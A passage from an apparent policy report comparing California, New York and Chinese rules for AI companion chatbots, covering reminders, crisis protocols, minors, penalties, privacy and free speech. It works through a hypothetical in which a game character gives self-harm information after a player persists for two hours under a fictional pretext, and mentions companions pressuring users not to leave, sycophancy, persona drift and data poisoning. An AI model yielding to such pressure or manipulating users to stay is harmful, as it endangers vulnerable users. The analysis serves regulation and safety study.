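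| Reminders in long sessions | Every three hours for known minors: take a break, and this is not a human | Every three hours for everyone: this is not a human | Every two hours for everyone: watch the time |
| Suicidal statements | A published protocol to prevent self-harm content and refer users to crisis services | A protocol with reasonable efforts to detect them and refer users to crisis services | Comfort and encouragement to seek help; in clear danger, intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
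| Minors | Reasonable measures against sexual images and against telling minors to engage in sexual conduct | No separate rules | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other companions under 14; a special mode for minors |
| Emotional dependence | No rule | No rule | No fostering of dependence through excessive agreement, no psychological manipulation, no obstructing users who want to leave |
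| Chat data for training | No rule | No rule | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Testing and reporting | Yearly report on crisis referrals and protocols from July 2027 | No rule | Safety assessment at launch, after major changes, and at one million registered or 100,000 monthly users |
| Penalties | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Warnings, suspension, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan |

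China's Measures cover far more of the problems that researchers have found in companions. A companion must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and the provider may not keep the conversation going to hold the user back. De Freitas and his co-authors recorded companions pressing users to stay after they said goodbye, and many of those replies would probably break that rule. The ban on excessive agreement addresses sycophancy. The consent rule limits one source of feedback-driven drift, although a thumbs-up on a harmless joke is unlikely to count as sensitive information.

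The Chinese fines are small. The maximum of 200,000 yuan, around $30,000, applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. New York's penalty could reach that sum in two days. A company has more reason to fear an order to stop the service. The Measures also allow heavier penalties under other Chinese laws.

SB 243 relies on private lawsuits, in which a user must show an injury that resulted from the violation. Someone who merely failed to see a notice would have trouble doing that.

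### A game character gives in after two hours

Suppose an adult is playing a game in which a ferryman character likes him more the longer they talk, and a relationship score tracks this across sessions. The player asks the ferryman about ways people harm themselves, and the ferryman refuses to answer. The player says it is for a story and keeps talking, and after two hours the ferryman answers.

In California, the studio would first claim the exemption for video games. SB 243 exempts a game's bot if it is limited to replies about the game and "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the game. The ferryman has just discussed self-harm. If "cannot" describes what the character does in practice, a successful jailbreak would remove the exemption. The studio could reply that "cannot" describes how it designed the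 character, since no studio can promise that a language model will never mention a subject. SB 243 does not settle which reading is right.

The exception may also discourage a useful safeguard. Epic wants characters on Fortnite islands to direct players with thoughts of self-harm to professional help, but a character that does this has arguably discussed self-harm, which it could avoid by changing the subject.

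If the exception doesn't apply, the persistent score is evidence that the ferryman can sustain a relationship, though a court would still have to decide whether he meets social needs. If he does, the studio would need a protocol for preventing self-harm content, because that duty covers adults. SB 243 doesn't require the protocol to work every time, so one bad answer doesn't prove a violation. The studio would also have to refer users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but it's unclear whether a question about a story expresses either. The studio wouldn't have to give the player a reminder, because he is an adult, and two hours is too short in any case. It would have to tell him the ferryman is artificial only if a reasonable player could mistake the ferryman for a human.

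New York's law has no exception for games, but it covers the ferryman only if he meets all three parts of its definition. He probably doesn't if he talks only about his boat or waits for the player to raise every subject, but he might if he remembers that the player had a bad week and asks how the player is sleeping. The studio would then have to give the player a notice at the start, but not another until three hours later. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the user expresses. A fictional question raises the same doubt here as in California, and the law does not otherwise forbid the ferryman's answer.

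China's rules have no exception for games either. A score that rewards emotional conversation suggests a continuing emotional service, but a studio could argue that it sells a game and that the ferryman is a minor part of it. The developers of Where Winds Meet, which has characters with affection ranks, would face the same question about their Chinese version.

If the Measures apply, the player must get a reminder about the time at about the moment the ferryman gives in. The ferryman's answer might violate the Measures, because they prohibit content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm and make no exception for fiction. A dry description that encourages neither might be lawful, although the Measures also ban other content that damages users' health. The duty to contact someone applies when a user clearly shows that his life is in danger, but a claim that it is only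 a story would usually obscure the danger.

What a user asks for matters as much as the trick used to get it. If the player had wanted a sexual scene, neither the California law nor the New York law would have limited what the ferryman could write for an adult, but China bans obscene content for everyone.

### The users these laws have in mind

New York's notices are for users who might forget they are talking to an AI, and its protocol is for users who openly say they are in danger. California's SB 243 also covers users the company knows are children. The Chinese Measures address users who may become dependent, neglect friends and make bad decisions under psychological pressure, and they require extra guidance for older people. All three sets of rules mostly treat the user as someone the product might harm, and they hardly address users who are trying to defeat a safeguard.

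Only China requires anything resembling resistance to a user who tries to exploit the model. Providers that train models must use methods such as adversarial training, which exposes a model during training to inputs designed to make it fail. They must also guard against data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, as in *LLM Hypnosis*. China's Measures set no limit on how often the model may still fail. The subjects they list for a safety assessment include training data, emergency responses and how long people use the service, but not tests of jailbreaks or long conversations.

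A lie about age can excuse a provider under California's SB 243, because the duties towards minors apply only when the provider "knows" the user is a minor. Companies therefore have little reason to check. In New York the lie makes no difference, since adults and children get the same protections. China's Measures require providers to take effective steps to identify minors, so a provider that accepted any birthdate without further checks would have a weak excuse. It could still argue that a 16-year-old had got around a reasonable system. The Measures don't define "effective", and they also require providers to protect privacy.

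None of the three jurisdictions' rules addresses users who lie about their purpose. Under the American laws, such a lie matters indirectly, because a user who calls a question fictional may not seem to have expressed anything about himself. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT is a matter of product law, and SB 243 expressly preserves duties under other laws.

### Adam's Law

California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, and the company publicly supported it (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026)). The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion, including the exception for games.

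The new law comes closer than the others to regulating rapport. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child through a special relationship
- flattering the child excessively
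- discouraging the child from taking breaks
- presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

Memory of earlier conversations must be off by default for children, and only a parent can turn it on. As an exception, a company may provide memory by default to users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures. These controls can stop the companion from recalling or extending earlier conversations on risky topics, or they can be other methods supported by research, including limits on conversations with many turns. This is the clearest recognition in any of these laws that safeguards can weaken as a relationship continues. However, the exception applies only to 16- and 17-year-olds, and a company that leaves memory off doesn't have to show that its safeguards keep working throughout one very long conversation.

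By default, a child may chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. The daily limit would have roughly halved the time Adam's family says he spent on ChatGPT, if ChatGPT had treated him as a child and his parents had kept the default settings.

All operators must either determine users' ages by prescribed methods or give everyone the protections for children. The main method uses an age bracket supplied by the operating system or app store, based on the age someone enters when setting up an account on the device. This is harder to change mid-chat than a birthdate typed into an app, but it can still be wrong. A company that followed the prescribed method would have a good argument that it had complied with the law.

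SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later date for the deletion. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* says SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements begin on 1 July. On a literal reading, children in California lose the three-hour reminder and the specific protections against sexual material for six months before the stronger rules replace them. The self-harm protocol continues, and companies can choose to keep their current settings.

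Operators must assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed companion. Independent audits come later, with the first due by January 2029 for existing products. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 243, amendments replaced third-party audits with self-reporting and exempted games, and the bill then lost some supporters. Adam's Law restores the audits, but until 2032 it exempts any operator with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. The exemption would almost certainly cover Character.AI, whose whole platform attracted a winning bid of less than $50 million. The audits will therefore apply to large general assistants before they apply to many dedicated companion apps.

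Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 1,000 children could cost $5 million, far more than a Chinese fine. Families can also sue over actual harm, though emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

### Whether reminders and disclosures work

Direct evidence on the required notices is limited, and what is known about attachment gives little reason to expect much from them. Ofcom's survey showed that many people feel connected to an AI character while knowing it is an AI, so they learn nothing new from a notice.

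Such a notice could even hurt a person who has no one else to talk to. Disclosure still helps users who are deceived, since they can't take the truth into account if they don't know it, but it isn't a remedy for dependence.

Reminders about time are more promising because people do lose track of it, but the reminders come late. Models can drift from their persona within 15 turns, which many people could reach in half an hour. The American rules also apply to "continuing" interactions and China's to continuous use, so someone who chats for 90 minutes before dinner and 90 minutes after may never see a reminder.

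A pop-up also doesn't affect the model unless the company adds something to the model's context window. None of the laws requires it, but a provider could repeat the persona's instructions there whenever it shows the user a legally required reminder. Repeating the instructions worked as a remedy in Li and colleagues' experiments.

Counts of crisis referrals have a similar weakness. If SB 243 had applied to Adam's conversations, OpenAI could have reported the many referrals it says ChatGPT gave him, even if ChatGPT had also supplied the information his family describes. The yearly count will also be hard to interpret, because it can rise when more users are in distress, when detection improves or when the software raises more false alarms. California requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, though, which may make the reports somewhat more useful.

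A company could test reminders fairly cheaply by showing them to a random half of its users at different intervals, then comparing how long people stayed, how they felt and whether they contacted anyone else. Regulators could ask for those results.

### Privacy, speech and cost

A company has to analyse private conversations to notice a suicidal statement, and it needs some idea of which users are children to protect them. China intrudes further by having providers ask users for information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. A user who fears that a companion will alert his family may stop confiding in it, or learn to describe his own troubles as a friend's.

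The laws answer part of this objection. SB 243 bars identifying details from the yearly reports. Supporters of Adam's Law say in a California State Senate press release that the age-bracket signal protects privacy because an app can learn that someone is under 18 without seeing a passport. When a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the company may offer a direct connection to a helpline instead of notifying a parent, and it must not notify a parent if that would put the child at serious risk. But in some of these cases, Adam's Law requires the company to keep the relevant chats for at least three years. Those records could help a family like the Raines learn what happened, but they are the kind that worried the states in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

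American companies can also object on free speech grounds, as Character Technologies did in Megan Garcia's lawsuit. A short factual notice is fairly easy to defend, because American courts have long allowed governments to require factual disclosures from businesses. Limits on session length and memory look like rules about design under Judge Conway's distinction. Adam's Law is more open to challenge where it restricts expression, such as flattery or a claim to have feelings. California could reply that it is regulating how a commercial product interacts with children, and that adults can still hear both. If a court struck down one of these clauses, the rest of the law would survive.

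The concern about speech is more serious in China, where the article that protects users from manipulation also bans content that endangers the state's honour or departs from core socialist values. A user who coaxes a companion into discussing a forbidden political subject is adversarial under this report's definition, but many people would consider the ban, rather than the user's conduct, harmful.

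In 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064. In his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature analysis of the bill, he wrote that teenagers must learn to use AI safely and that the state shouldn't "effectively ban" it for them. Adam's Law fits that view, since it permits companions for children but restricts how the companions behave. China bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, so Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup* is misleading on this point when it describes the Chinese rules as guidelines rather than outright bans.

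Industry groups also objected to the cost. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, TechNet complained that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243, and American Innovators Network warned of disproportionate costs for start-ups. The final law deals with the overlap by deleting the old duties. Small companies below the revenue threshold are exempt from the audits but must still assess risks and build the controls.

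### How Chinese companies responded

The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, were withdrawing humanlike custom agents instead of adapting them (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*). Like Epic's islands, customised characters are hard to supervise because one company must answer for personas that many other people have written.

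Withdrawing companions protects users from bad ones but also takes away good ones. Some people grieve when they lose a companion, as Replika's users did. The Measures require providers to give advance notice, where possible, before ending a service, but don't require them to help the people who depended on it. Users may also move to smaller or foreign apps that follow fewer of the rules, so a count of disabled characters would not show whether people were safer.

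### Europe and other American measures

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities because of age, disability or social or economic situation. A companion that begs a user to stay for another minute is probably manipulative but would rarely cause significant harm, though one that talked a dependent user out of treatment might. Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. None of these rules addresses users who manipulate the AI.

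In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companions, make money from engagement and limit harm to children. The Commission is collecting this information for a study, and the orders are not accusations of lawbreaking. Such studies can take years, and the Commission's study of social media companies took almost four to produce a report. The Italian fine against Replika's developer, by contrast, was for specific violations of an existing privacy law.

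State legislatures have moved faster. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* counts more than two dozen state measures on children, social media and AI in 2026. They include California's SB 867, also signed in September, which bans making and selling toys with chatbots for children under 16. The ban lasts four years. A New York bill to prohibit companion features considered unsafe for minors had reached its third reading, the stage before a floor vote, in the version the State Senate had published by August 2026.
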